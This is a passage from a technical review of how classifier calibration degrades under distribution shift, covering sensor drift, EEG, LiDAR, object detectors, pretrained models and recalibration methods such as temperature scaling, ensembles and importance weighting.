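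Ma and Xiao measured drift without testing a classifier, but the formula gives a rough idea of how drift would affect one. Their sensors had random noise of about 0.092°C. Suppose a classifier used one such reading to separate two states 0.2°C apart. An offset of 0.1°C would change the logarithm of the odds by 2 × 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.092², or about 2.4, slightly more than the change of 2 in the example above. If the states were 20°C and 60°C, the same offset would make no practical difference.

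The correction in *RASC* compares each sensor with its neighbours, and it reduced local irregularities by 71%. This comparison cannot reveal an offset that all the sensors share, so the method needs a few sensors known to be accurate (12 of the 256 in this test). It also has trouble separating gain from offset when the temperature hardly varies. In a test with large artificial errors, the estimated offsets were wrong by 2.68°C and the gains by 0.125, but these errors almost cancelled at the array's temperature of about 22°C, so the corrected readings were accurate there. They would presumably be much worse at 60°C.

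Gas sensors can drift much further. *AutoML for Multi-Class Anomaly Compensation of Sensor Drift* (2025) reproduces measurements from a sensor array in a wind tunnel over 16 months. The sensors' baseline resistance, measured before any gas arrived, jumped between recording sessions and drifted within some of them. The experimenters had presented the gases in batches, so the baseline often correlated with which gas came next. A classifier trained on such data could partly recognise a gas from the baseline. If developers chose the held-out data at random from the same sessions, this shortcut would work there too, and the classifier could look accurate and well calibrated, but it would fail once the gases came in a different order.

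*LDAC-Net* (2026) reports accuracy, but not calibration, on a 62-channel array that drifted over twelve months. Four standard networks classified 43% to 59% of the raw recordings correctly. One remedy is to replace each reading with its difference from the reading 100 steps earlier, which cancels any constant offset. This improved three of the networks, the best to 63%, and made the fourth slightly worse. A network that learned which time differences to use reached 71%.

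### Changed gain and moved or replaced sensors

The effect of a change in gain depends on where the noise arises. If the sensor's response to the machine halves while its electronics remain as noisy as before, accuracy falls to 69%, as it did when the noise doubled, because the signal is again half as large relative to the noise. Mean confidence falls only to 80%. If an amplifier instead doubles both the signal and the noise, accuracy does not change, but mean confidence rises to 92% because the readings are further from zero.

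In both cases the correct probability is sigmoid(x), so a temperature of 2 repairs the calibration. But anyone who monitored only accuracy would see a serious problem with the weak sensor and nothing wrong with the amplifier.

Moving a sensor away from its source weakens the signal. The dataset in *A Universal and Robust Framework for Multiple Gas Recognition* (2025) comes from nine identical modules of eight gas sensors, with recordings at six positions between 1 and 4 metres from where the gas escaped. The concentration fell steeply with distance, and at 4 metres the response was close to the noise floor, the level below which noise hides a signal. A classifier developed at 1 metre and used at 4 metres would have at least the same problem as in the example of the weakened sensor. These measurements do not include calibration.

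Replacing a sensor usually changes gain, offset and noise together. Taking off a wearable sensor and putting it back on slightly differently can do the same. Electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, has this problem in nearly every session. The review *Non-Stationarity in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Cecotti, Shah and colleagues, 2025) lists the physical causes. Electrodes end up in slightly different places. Drying gel, sweat and the tension of the cap change the electrical contact, which adds noise and distorts the amplitude. Eye movements and muscle activity add large signals, while tiredness and wandering attention change the brain activity itself.

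Cecotti and colleagues say that covariate shift is a common cause of the resulting loss of accuracy. With electrodes, the problem may be worse than that. If a poor contact halves the measured amplitude, the same reading corresponds to a stronger brain signal than before, which is a concept shift.

Zhou and Liu (2026), in *GRAFT-EEG*, measured calibration after a change of this sort. Their classifier uses EEG to decide whether a person is imagining moving their left or right hand. They used five public datasets with 253 participants in total, recorded with between 22 and 64 electrodes. Each time, they trained the classifier and fitted a temperature for recalibration on four of the datasets, then tested on the fifth without having used any of its signals.

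| Test dataset | Balanced accuracy | ECE before recalibration | ECE after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNCI | 64.3% | 0.065 | 0.076 |
| Shin | 63.3% | 0.039 | 0.058 |
| Lee | 60.3% | 0.046 | 0.032 |
| PhysioNet | 58.2% | 0.084 | 0.037 |
| Cho | 58.2% | 0.074 | 0.034 |
| Average | 60.9% | 0.062 | 0.047 |

Recalibration improved calibration on average but worsened it on BNCI and Shin, the two datasets on which the classifier was most accurate. The Brier score shows the same pattern. A plausible explanation is that the fitted temperature lowered confidence on every dataset, which suited the harder ones but made the classifier underconfident on the easier ones. With only five datasets, the pattern could also be a coincidence. Either way, someone using the classifier on a new dataset would not know whether to apply the recalibration.

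The low ECE values do not mean the probabilities are useful. On PhysioNet, the Brier score before recalibration was 0.248, barely better than the 0.25 a classifier would get by always giving each hand a probability of 0.5.

Zhou and Liu also deliberately corrupted the test signals, but reported only accuracy for these tests. Noise as strong as the signal lowered accuracy by 3.8 percentage points, and noise ten times as strong lowered it by 8.9. Removing a random quarter of the electrodes lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, while removing a quarter that were next to each other lowered it by 5.2. Neighbouring electrodes record similar signals, which would explain why the remaining ones can make up for scattered losses more easily than for a missing region.

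### Weather and light

Weather can change a reading in ways that no gain or offset describes. LiDAR, for example, measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Dreissig, Scheuble and colleagues (2023) explain in *Survey on LiDAR Perception in Adverse Weather Conditions* that fog, rain and snow scatter these pulses. Some come back too early and produce a false point in mid-air, and others never come back. The remaining reflections also change in brightness. Heavier rain does not always make the data worse.

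Kong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Calib3D*, measured the calibration of networks that assign a class, such as "road" or "pedestrian", to every LiDAR point. The table shows the ECE of one widely used network, MinkUNet, on two driving datasets recorded with different laser scanners. The weather and faults are simulated.

| Condition | nuScenes | nuScenes, with temperature scaling | SemanticKITTI | SemanticKITTI, with temperature scaling |
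|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.5% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Wet ground | 2.6% | 2.5% | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Fog | 5.5% | 5.4% | 12.7% | 12.6% |
| Snow | 13.8% | 13.3% | 7.1% | 7.0% |
| Motion blur | 9.5% | 9.3% | 11.3% | 11.2% |
| Interference between sensors | 13.6% | 13.0% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| Different sensor | 4.3% | 4.2% | 3.2% | 3.1% |

Some changes did almost no harm, including wet ground and, on SemanticKITTI, a different sensor. Others multiplied the error by four or five. Temperature scaling made little difference anywhere.

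It is hard to find a rule for which changes are dangerous. Under interference, MinkUNet was much worse calibrated on nuScenes than on SemanticKITTI. The reverse was true for another network, FRNet, which had an ECE of 2.4% on nuScenes and 20.9% on SemanticKITTI. Motion blur raised FRNet's ECE to 33.7% on nuScenes but only to 5.9% on SemanticKITTI. A developer who tested one network on one dataset could easily draw the wrong conclusion about another network or dataset.

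Kong and colleagues also found that real networks can be overconfident about far objects, as the invented vehicle classifier was. Their networks were less accurate on distant points, where LiDAR data are sparse, but their confidence did not fall to match. Their method therefore raises the temperature with distance, multiplying it by k₁d + k₂, where d is the distance to the point and k₁ and k₂ are fitted numbers. It also uses a higher base temperature for points on which the network is already unsure. Averaged over the eight kinds of corruption on nuScenes, this reduced MinkUNet's ECE from 6.8% to 5.6%, while an ordinary temperature reduced it to 6.6%. Most of the error that the corruption caused remained.

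*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026) trained five object detectors on 12,424 camera images of clear daytime traffic. It then tested them, without adapting them, on other clear images and on 3,134 images taken in real fog, rain or snow, or at night. A detector draws boxes around objects and gives each box a class and a confidence. Mahin and colleagues counted a box as correct if its class was right and it overlapped the true box well enough. The last column shows how far mean average precision, an accuracy score that penalises both missed objects and false boxes, fell at night.

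| Detector | ECE, clear | ECE, fog | ECE, rain | ECE, snow | ECE, night | Loss of accuracy at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.016 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.014 | 58% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.020 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.017 | 0.014 | 53% |
| YOLO11m | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.202 | 0.244 | 0.284 | 0.237 | 0.256 | 50% |
| DETR | 0.438 | 0.531 | 0.548 | 0.539 | 0.579 | 63% |

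The three YOLO detectors are the clearest example here of calibration holding up when conditions change. Their ECE was slightly lower in bad weather than in clear weather, even at night, when they lost more than half of their accuracy. Faster R-CNN and DETR were poorly calibrated to begin with, and their calibration got worse in every condition. How much accuracy a detector kept did not predict whether its calibration held up. Over all four conditions, Faster R-CNN kept the largest share of its clear-weather accuracy, 80% compared with 73% to 75% for the YOLO detectors.

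Mahin and colleagues conclude that the YOLO detectors' confidence is more reliable across weather conditions. That is true of the boxes the detectors draw, but ECE leaves out the objects they miss, because a missed object has no box and therefore no confidence score. YOLOv8n found 49% of the buses in clear weather and 9% at night, and the buses it missed could not raise its ECE.

Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença (2026), in *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, a survey of detectors in new conditions, explain why later corrections cannot recover missed objects. Many detectors first propose regions that might contain an object and then classify each region. If the first step proposes no region around an object, improving the second step will not help. Recalibration will not help either, because it only adjusts the confidence of existing boxes.

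ECE on detections can also hide large calibration errors among the few confident boxes that a car would act on. A detector can output many boxes with a confidence close to zero, nearly all of them wrong. These boxes are well calibrated, so including them in the calculation lowers the average error. This may partly explain the very low ECE of the YOLO detectors.

The cameras and streets also changed along with the weather, because the clear images came from one collection (BDD100K) and the bad-weather images from another (ACDC). All five detectors were about as accurate in fog as in clear weather, which suggests that the fog images were fairly easy. Some of the figures for single classes are based on very few objects, such as 23 buses in fog and 22 trucks at night. The ECE figures are less affected by small samples because they cover all classes together.

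### Simulated training data

Developers often train on simulated readings because real faults are rare and labels for real data are expensive. To build the simulator, they have to assume values for the real sensor's gain, offset and noise. If they train the two-state classifier on simulated readings with a noise of 1 and the real sensor has a noise of 2, the classifier is overconfident by 19 percentage points from its first day in use, although nothing has drifted. Held-out data from the same simulator have the same incorrect noise level, so the classifier would look perfectly calibrated on them.

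For LiDAR in bad weather, Dreissig and colleagues distinguish between recordings made in real weather, real clear-weather scans with artificial weather added, and fully simulated scans. To add fog or snow to a scan, a program typically calculates how much light from each laser pulse would come back from the object and how much from particles in the air. It replaces the true point with a false one if the particles return more light, and deletes the point if the light from the object falls below the noise threshold.

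It is difficult to check how realistic simulated bad weather is. Some researchers compare it with recordings from weather chambers, but these do not fully reproduce real conditions either. Others accept a simulation if training on it improves a network's performance in real bad weather. That is a sensible test for accuracy but weak evidence about calibration, since a network can make better predictions and still be overconfident.

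Kong and colleagues trained and tested three networks on simulated LiDAR scans. The ECE was 1.7% for PolarNet, 2.4% for MinkUNet and 2.2% for SPVCNN. On the real scans of nuScenes, the same types of network had ECEs of 4.2%, 2.5% and 2.6%. They suggest that simulated scans are less complex than real ones and advise extra caution when transferring such models to real use. Only PolarNet shows a large difference, so this is weak evidence of a general pattern. The comparison also does not test networks trained on simulated scans on real ones, which is the case that matters most for deployment.

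Overestimating the noise in a simulator is safer than underestimating it, but it makes the classifier underconfident. If the two-state classifier is trained on readings with a noise of 1 and the real sensor has a noise of 0.5, it will be right 98% of the time with a mean confidence of 85%. A gate with a threshold of 0.9 would then act on only 42% of the readings, even though the correct probability is above 0.9 for 93% of them.

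## The view that stronger models keep their calibration

Most of the classifiers above lost their calibration in the same way: accuracy fell and confidence stayed high. Some researchers think this is a weakness of older or smaller models, not of classifiers in general. They expect larger and better pretrained models to lose less accuracy when the data shift, and they expect the confidence of those models to fall roughly in step with their accuracy. (Pretraining means training a model on a large general dataset before adapting it to the task at hand.)

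A simple equation separates the two parts of the claim. Let G be a classifier's mean confidence minus its accuracy, so that G is positive if the classifier is overconfident on average. If a shift lowers accuracy by A and mean confidence by C, then

G after the shift = G before the shift + (A − C).

ECE is never smaller than the absolute value of G. According to this view, a strong model has a small A and a C close to A, so its G hardly changes.

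### The 2021 comparison of model families

Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that larger and more accurate networks tended to be worse calibrated. Minderer and colleagues tested in 2021 whether this was still true of 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Some were convolutional networks, which search for the same small patterns all over an image. Others used newer designs without convolutions, such as the Vision Transformer (ViT), which cuts an image into patches and learns how they relate to each other.

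They tested the models on ordinary ImageNet pictures and on ImageNet-C, which contains the same pictures with blur, pixelation and other corruptions at five levels of severity. They also used three sets of new images: photographs gathered in the same way as the originals (ImageNet-V2), drawings and sculptures (ImageNet-R), and photographs that an older network, ResNet-50, tends to misclassify (ImageNet-A).

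ViT and MLP-Mixer, which do not use convolutions, were among the best calibrated models on ordinary images, and their calibration worsened more slowly as corruption increased. Within most families, the larger models were slightly worse calibrated on ordinary images but better calibrated under severe corruption. On the new images, more accurate models also tended to have a lower ECE. Minderer and colleagues concluded that it is reasonable to hope that good calibration on ordinary data will carry over to unexpected data. Ovadia and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, but they compared methods for improving calibration, not families of models.

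The study provides little evidence that pretraining on more data improves calibration. Minderer and colleagues pretrained versions of one convolutional network on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After temperature scaling, their ECEs on ordinary images were 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185. More data made the networks more accurate without consistently changing their calibration, so Minderer and colleagues suspected that the architecture mattered more.

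They also asked which model to choose when one is more accurate and another is better calibrated. In their scenario, a classifier can decline to answer when its confidence is low, for a fixed penalty. They compared two networks, one with a classification error lower by 0.08 and the other with an ECE lower by 0.009. The more accurate network had the lower overall penalty when the classifier declined at most 70% of cases. But this calculation fixes the share of cases declined, so the result depends on how well confidence ranks the predictions, and hardly at all on whether predictions made with 0.80 confidence are right 80% of the time. Miscalibration changes how often a gate with a fixed threshold acts, so the advice to prefer accuracy may not apply to it.

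### Newer models that start out underconfident

In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) repeated the test with a later generation of models. They compared three newer networks (the convolutional ConvNeXt and the transformers BEiT and EVA) with three older ones (the convolutional ResNet-50 and the transformers ViT and Swin). Their shifted data were ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and 95 corrupted versions of ImageNet (19 types of corruption, each at five severities).

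On ordinary images, the newer networks were more accurate but worse calibrated. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, while ViT had 81.8% and 0.038. The newer networks were underconfident, unlike those Guo and colleagues had studied. If ConvNeXt was underconfident at every confidence level, its mean confidence was about 77%. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and ViT's to 0.021.

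As the corruption became more severe, all six networks lost accuracy. ECE rose for the older networks, as in earlier studies, but fell for the newer ones. The same happened on the new photographs of ImageNet-V2, where ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older networks and fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer ones.

On ImageNet-A, a much harder test, the newer networks' calibration stayed roughly stable, while the older networks' calibration became far worse. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the older networks, because ImageNet-A consists of images chosen because ResNet-50 gets them wrong, and ResNet-50 is one of the three older networks. ImageNet-V2 has no such bias, so it is better evidence for a difference between the generations.

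### Underconfidence as a margin

Hekler and colleagues attribute the falling ECE to the direction of the change. A shift usually raises confidence relative to accuracy, which makes A − C positive. This makes the classifier more overconfident if G starts at zero or above, but first brings it closer to calibration if G starts below zero.

In the two-state sensor example, suppose developers train the classifier on readings with a noise of 2, but the real sensor has a noise of 1. The classifier gives state A a probability of sigmoid(x/2), when the correct value is sigmoid(2x), so it is underconfident. Fitting a temperature on real readings gives T = 1/4, which corrects the probabilities exactly. The table shows the classifier with and without this temperature as the sensor becomes noisier.

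| Noise | Accuracy | Mean confidence without recalibration | Mean confidence after recalibration at a noise of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 64% | 84% |
| 2 | 69% | 69% | 88% |
| 3 | 63% | 74% | 92% |

Without recalibration, the classifier is underconfident by 20 percentage points at first, perfectly calibrated when the noise doubles, and overconfident by 11 points when it triples. The recalibrated version is identical to the original two-state classifier, so it is again overconfident by 19 points when the noise doubles, and by almost 30 when it triples.

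More generally, let m be the initial underconfidence, so that G = −m, and let d = A − C be the rise in confidence relative to accuracy. After the shift, the original classifier has a gap of d − m. Recalibration on the old data sets G to zero, so the recalibrated classifier has a gap of about d after the shift (not exactly d, because the new temperature also changes how confidence responds to the shift). Recalibration therefore makes the gap larger in size once d is greater than m/2. For ConvNeXt, where m is about 0.094, this would happen once d exceeded about five percentage points.

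The experiments fit this explanation. Temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 at the fourth level of corruption and by 0.034 at the fifth. Three other, more elaborate recalibration methods also worsened EVA's calibration at these levels. Recalibration improved ConvNeXt's calibration on ImageNet-V2 but worsened it on the more difficult ImageNet-A. It helped ResNet-50 and ViT on both datasets, as one would expect for networks that had no such margin to lose.

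*Beyond Overconfidence* recommends ConvNeXt because it withstands shift well, and suggests temperature scaling to fix its poor calibration on ordinary data. These two recommendations partly conflict, because temperature scaling removes the underconfidence that accounts for part of ConvNeXt's robustness.

Keeping the margin has drawbacks too. At a noise of 1, a gate with a threshold of 0.8 acts on only 4% of readings without recalibration, compared with 67% after it. A device that almost never acts is safe from overconfidence but not much use. Developers would also have to know how large a shift to expect before they could choose a sensible margin.

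The margin probably does not fully explain the ImageNet results. Confidence rose less relative to accuracy in the newer networks than in the older ones, and the newer networks had a lower ECE under severe shift even after recalibration. This is the best evidence in the study for the original claim because it does not depend on where the networks started.

Hekler and colleagues suspect that the cause is pretraining on huge numbers of similar images, but say they did not separate its effect from those of architecture and other aspects of training. ViT counts against this explanation because it was also pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, yet it behaved like the other older networks. The study cannot settle the question because it included only one model of each design.

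### Medical, satellite and microscope images

Hekler and colleagues then adapted four of the networks to medical images: 780 ultrasound images of the breast, 5,586 chest X-rays of children, 10,015 photographs of skin lesions and 109,309 scans of the retina. On all four datasets, the convolutional networks (ResNet and ConvNeXt) were more accurate and better calibrated than the transformers (ViT and BEiT), regardless of the networks' generation. Minderer and colleagues had found the reverse on ImageNet.

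They tested only the skin images under shift, using 15 types of artificial corruption. ECE rose along with classification error for all four networks, including the newer BEiT and ConvNeXt, so the fall in ECE seen on ImageNet did not recur. ECE rose least for BEiT, and ConvNeXt had the lowest ECE under corruption. A developer could reasonably prefer these two networks, but should not expect them to stay well calibrated under shift.

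Lehmann and colleagues tested 16 encoders on satellite and aerial images. These include three pairs from the same family, which allow a rough test of the effect of model size. The table gives accuracy on clean images, and ECE both on clean images and at the third level of each corruption.

| Encoder | Accuracy, clean | ECE, clean | ECE, cloud | ECE, sensor noise | ECE, motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
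| ResNet-18 | 0.810 | 0.039 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ResNet-50 (larger) | 0.829 | 0.030 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| ViT-B | 0.835 | 0.024 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.06 |
| ViT-L (larger) | 0.870 | 0.020 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| OLMoEarth tiny | 0.775 | 0.026 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| OLMoEarth base (larger) | 0.837 | 0.044 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.21 |

The larger ResNet and the larger ViT were at least as well calibrated as the smaller versions under every corruption, as Minderer and colleagues would predict. The larger OLMoEarth, an encoder pretrained on satellite data, was worse calibrated than the smaller one in every condition, despite being more accurate on clean images. Even where size helped, it did not help enough, because confidence scores with an ECE of 0.43 are useless for any gate.

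Pretraining on relevant data did not protect calibration either. The eight encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images had an average ECE of 0.034 on clean images, compared with 0.038 for the seven pretrained on everyday photographs. At the third level of sensor noise, the averages were 0.69 for the first group and 0.43 for the second. The first group had the higher ECE in all 15 combinations of corruption and severity, and it was no more accurate under shift. The groups also differ in architecture, size and training procedure, so the relevant pretraining may not have caused the higher ECE.

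These encoders were at a disadvantage because Lehmann and colleagues kept them frozen, whereas almost all the models in the ImageNet studies had been trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet. Fine-tuning might have produced better results. In their comparison of recalibration methods, Roschewitz and colleagues found that fine-tuned foundation models (large models pretrained on broad data) were better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch.

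Frozen encoders also did badly after a real change of instrument, which matters because artificial corruption might exaggerate the problem. In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, Sharma and Tapadiva (2026) used 15 pretrained encoders to sort white blood cells into five types. They trained a simple classifier for each encoder on images from one microscope system, then tested it on images from three other sources, one of which involved a smartphone camera.

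The classifiers were nearly perfect on the original system, with a mean ECE of 0.004, but on the other sources their mean ECE was 0.35. Fitting a temperature on the original system reduced this only to 0.32, while fitting one with labels from the new source reduced it to 0.07. Because the classifiers started with almost no calibration error, they had no underconfidence to offset the effect of the shift. DinoBloom-L, the most accurate encoder on the original system, came tenth of 15 on the source where the shift was greatest.

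### Time series, wearables and LiDAR

As of 2026, no published study seems to have measured whether larger or better pretrained models for wearables, gas sensors or LiDAR stay calibrated under shift. Existing studies either measure calibration on data that hasn't shifted or test models under shift without measuring their calibration.

Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy: Are Time Series Foundation Models Well-Calibrated?*, tested five pretrained forecasting models on six datasets, including glucose and heart-rate readings. These models predict future values instead of classes, so calibration means that, for example, 90% of the actual values fall below the predicted 90th percentile. The gap between the expected and actual percentages, averaged over nine percentiles, was around 5 percentage points or less on every dataset except one about patents. The pretrained models were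 better calibrated than two conventional ones and were not consistently overconfident.

Adler and colleagues attribute this to the training, which directly rewards accurate percentiles. If they are right, the result may not extend to classifiers, which developers train differently. Adler and colleagues leave the effect of distribution shift to future work.

*EIDOS* (2026), which introduces a pretrained forecasting model, comes closer to a test under shift. It compares that model with another, Chronos-2, as input noise increases, using the continuous ranked probability score. This score compares the whole predicted distribution with the actual value, and lower is better. Chronos-2 scored better on clean data (0.481 against 0.547) but slightly worse at the highest noise level (0.725 against 0.720), so the model that was stronger on clean data lost more. The score combines calibration with the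 precision of the forecasts, so it cannot show how much of the loss was due to calibration.

The other half of the claim, that strong models lose less accuracy, also looks doubtful for time series. In *TS-Fault*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 21 forecasting models histories containing simulated faults, such as a sensor whose drift spreads to other readings. The three pretrained models had the largest average increases in error. The squared error of one, TimesFM, rose from 0.52 to 163, while that of an LSTM, a much older type of recurrent network, rose only from 0.73 to 0.78.

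Averages exaggerate the contrast because a few extreme cases dominate them. The pretrained models ranked 10th, 17th and 18th for robustness by median relative increase in error. Repeating the last reading also produced an error of about 130 on the faulty data, which suggests that some faults pushed readings far outside their normal range. In that case, a model that relied little on recent readings would look robust. Still, these results do not suggest that pretraining protects a forecaster from a broken sensor.

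For gas sensors, *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Ready for E-Nose Data?* (2026) found that pretrained models were of limited use until fine-tuned. For wearables, *REFIT* (2026) measures how much accuracy a fixed model loses when people put their sensors on differently. LiDAR research does cover calibration, but mostly to compare training methods. *Invascal* (2026), for instance, compares loss functions on three datasets from different scanners and surroundings.

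Microphone data provides a little more evidence. *Beyond Discrimination* (2026) applied two widely used pretrained bird-call recognition models, Perch and BirdNET, to field recordings. Both needed recalibration before their scores could usefully be combined with information about where each species lives. *Uncertainty Calibration of Multi-Label Bird Sound Classifiers* (2025) warns that calibration varies between settings, so a threshold that works in one may not work in another.

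The most encouraging result comes from electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. *A Vision Transformer for ECG-Based Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2026) tested a group of transformers that estimate the probability that a patient's heart pumps too weakly. On 4,092 external cases, the mean prediction was 28.4%, although only 8.72% of patients had the condition. The paper attributes the excess to training that gave extra weight to the rarer, positive cases. Platt scaling fitted on the developers' own held-out data reduced the mean prediction on the external cases to 8.6% and the Brier score from 0.121 to 0.061.

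Here a recalibration did carry over to new data, but the error it corrected came from the training procedure and was therefore present in both datasets. The result shows that the external cases were similar enough to the developers' own for one correction to fit both. There was no weaker model for comparison, so the result cannot show that the transformers' strength contributed.

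## The view that calibration can be prepared for shift before deployment

The correction fitted to the electrocardiogram models worked on new patients because the models made the same error on them as on the old patients. Some researchers think developers can prepare for shift instead of relying on such luck. They accept that a recalibration fitted on ordinary held-out data often fails elsewhere, so they change the data, the fitting procedure or the training to make calibration more likely to hold after deployment. Every such method still needs an assumption about the live data, though a weaker one than the usual assumption that live data look like held-out data. The methods differ mainly in which weaker assumption they make.

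### Lowering confidence in advance

In 2021, Tomani, Gruber and colleagues proposed adding noise to the held-out images before fitting the recalibration, in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*. For each image, a program randomly chooses whether to push each input value up or down. It then picks one of ten noise levels, from almost no damage to so much that the network can only guess, and draws the size of the push from a bell curve of that width. Temperature scaling, isotonic regression or another method is then fitted as usual, using the noisy images and their original labels. Because the network makes more mistakes on these images, the fitted function usually lowers the network's confidence.

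Fitting the temperature on held-out readings with added noise assumes that random noise affects accuracy and confidence in much the same way as whatever shift occurs in use. Suppose the developers of the two-state sensor expect its noise to double, and add enough noise to the held-out readings to match. The fitted temperature is then 4, which is exactly right if the noise does double. If the noise never changes, the classifier is underconfident by 20 percentage points. If the sensor instead develops an offset, no temperature can correct it.

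Tomani and colleagues tested the idea on distortions they had not used for fitting, such as rotation, zoom and blur, each at ten strengths. The table gives the average ECE for four of their eleven networks.

| Network and images | Temperature scaling, ordinary fit | Temperature scaling, damaged images | Isotonic regression, ordinary fit | Isotonic regression, damaged images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
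| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 0.158 | 0.053 | 0.176 | 0.049 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.049 | 0.050 | 0.142 | 0.037 |
| VGG19, ImageNet | 0.045 | 0.093 | 0.122 | 0.029 |
| EfficientNet-B7, ImageNet | 0.135 | 0.074 | 0.132 | 0.049 |

Isotonic regression improved for all eleven networks, and its average ECE fell from 0.152 to 0.060. Temperature scaling improved less, from 0.106 to 0.074, and its ECE doubled for VGG19 on ImageNet. It applies a single temperature to everything from clean images to unrecognisable ones, so it is not surprising that the temperature sometimes fits poorly.

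Another way to lower confidence is to add images unrelated to the task to the held-out set before fitting the recalibration. Roschewitz and colleagues used photographs of textures, even for networks that classify mammograms. They added about one texture for every ten held-out images and labelled each "all classes equally likely". Suppose a two-class classifier has a confidence of 0.90 on 1,000 held-out images, is right on 900 of them, and has the same confidence on 100 textures. The best single confidence for the mixture is (900 + 50) / 1,100, or 0.86, which corresponds to a temperature of about 1.2.

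With temperature scaling, the added images can raise the fitted temperature but never lower it, because outputs closer to equal probabilities fit their labels better. The method therefore makes the classifier underconfident before the shift, as some newer networks are by accident, and relies on the shift to roughly cancel that underconfidence. This would explain why the choice of images seems to matter little.

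Ensembles lower confidence more selectively. Developers train several networks separately and average their probabilities. If two networks give "pedestrian" a probability of 0.9 and a third gives it 0.1, the average is 0.63. An ensemble's confidence cannot exceed the average confidence of its members, and it falls furthest below that average where they disagree. The method relies on the members disagreeing more on inputs they are likely to get wrong.

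That is plausible for a blurred photograph, and ensembles did best in most of the tests by Ovadia and colleagues. It is less plausible for a sensor fault that no member can detect. In the two-state example, every well-trained member outputs sigmoid(2x). If the noise doubles, they all become overconfident in the same way, so averaging their outputs does not reduce the overconfidence.

### Predicting the right temperature

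Lowering confidence everywhere is unnecessary if only some conditions need it. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (Yu, Bates and colleagues, 2022) proposes choosing a different temperature for each input. The method needs labelled data from several known environments (domains), such as hospitals with different scanners. It fits a separate temperature in each environment, then trains a linear regression to predict these temperatures from the network's internal representation of each input. The regression predicts a temperature for each new input, so nobody has to specify which environment the input came from.

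The gain was large on microscope images of cells. Yu and colleagues fitted the regression on four sets of experiments and tested it on fourteen others. For a ResNet-50, the average ECE in the new experiments was 26.2% without recalibration, 13.8% with one temperature for all the data and 5.3% with predicted temperatures. ECE for the same type of network fell only from 5.7% to 4.6% on corrupted ImageNet pictures and from 10.8% to 9.8% on photographs of landmarks.

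The method should work if the new environment resembles a known one or a mixture of known ones. The input must also contain enough information to identify its environment. No function could choose between temperatures of 1 and 4 from a single reading of the two-state sensor, but a network given two seconds of signal might be able to.

Roschewitz and colleagues call it highly impractical to expect labelled data that come from several environments and also capture the later shift. That judgement seems too harsh for a manufacturer with sensors already running in twenty plants, but fair for a first installation.

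### Weighting the held-out examples

Under covariate shift, developers who know how the mix of inputs will change can calculate the right correction. The weight w(x) says how much more common an input is in live data than in held-out data. Let rᵢ be 1 if the classifier is right on held-out example i and 0 if it is wrong. Then, summing over the examples with confidence v,

estimated live accuracy at v = Σᵢ w(xᵢ) rᵢ / Σᵢ w(xᵢ)

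Suppose the vehicle example has 900 held-out objects. The classifier is right on 570 of the 600 near ones, which each have a weight of 1/2, and on 150 of the 300 far ones, which each have a weight of 2. The weighted estimate of accuracy is (285 + 300) / (300 + 600) = 0.65, exactly the accuracy in open country. A recalibration fitted with these weights replaces the confidence of 0.80 with 0.65 before the vehicle leaves the city.

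This is importance weighting. If the developers do not know the weights, they can estimate them from unlabelled readings, perhaps collected during a trial installation. They train a second classifier to tell these readings from the held-out ones. If it is trained on equal numbers of both and gives a reading an 80% chance of coming from the new setting, that reading's weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

The method cannot assign weights to readings that never occur in the held-out data. If half of the objects in open country were of a new kind, the weighted examples would represent only the other half. Live accuracy could then be anything from 0.33 to 0.83, depending on how well the classifier handled the new kind.

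The weighted estimate becomes unreliable well before the held-out and live readings stop overlapping. Suppose the held-out readings follow a bell curve and the live readings follow the same curve, shifted sideways. A few held-out readings near the edge then receive very large weights and dominate the estimate. A common measure of the remaining information is (Σw)² / Σw², the number of equally weighted readings that would give about the same precision. With 10,000 held-out readings, that number is about 3,700 after a shift of one standard deviation, about 180 after two, and about one after three.

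Weighting also does not correct for sensor drift. It assumes that the classifier is as accurate at each reading as it was on the old data, but drift changes that accuracy. Weighting is therefore more useful for sensor classifiers when the surroundings change than when the hardware ages.

### Calibration in every environment and every group

Weights are specific to one new setting, and developers have to estimate them again for the next. An alternative is to demand more of the classifier on the data they already have. A classifier is calibrated across environments if, for every known environment e and every confidence p,

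P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p, environment e) = p

A classifier that is calibrated in each of several environments stays calibrated on any mixture of them. If its 80% predictions are right 80% of the time in every environment, they are also right 80% of the time in the mixture. There is reason to hope for some protection under other shifts too, and Wald and colleagues studied in 2021 how calibration relates to performance on new distributions.

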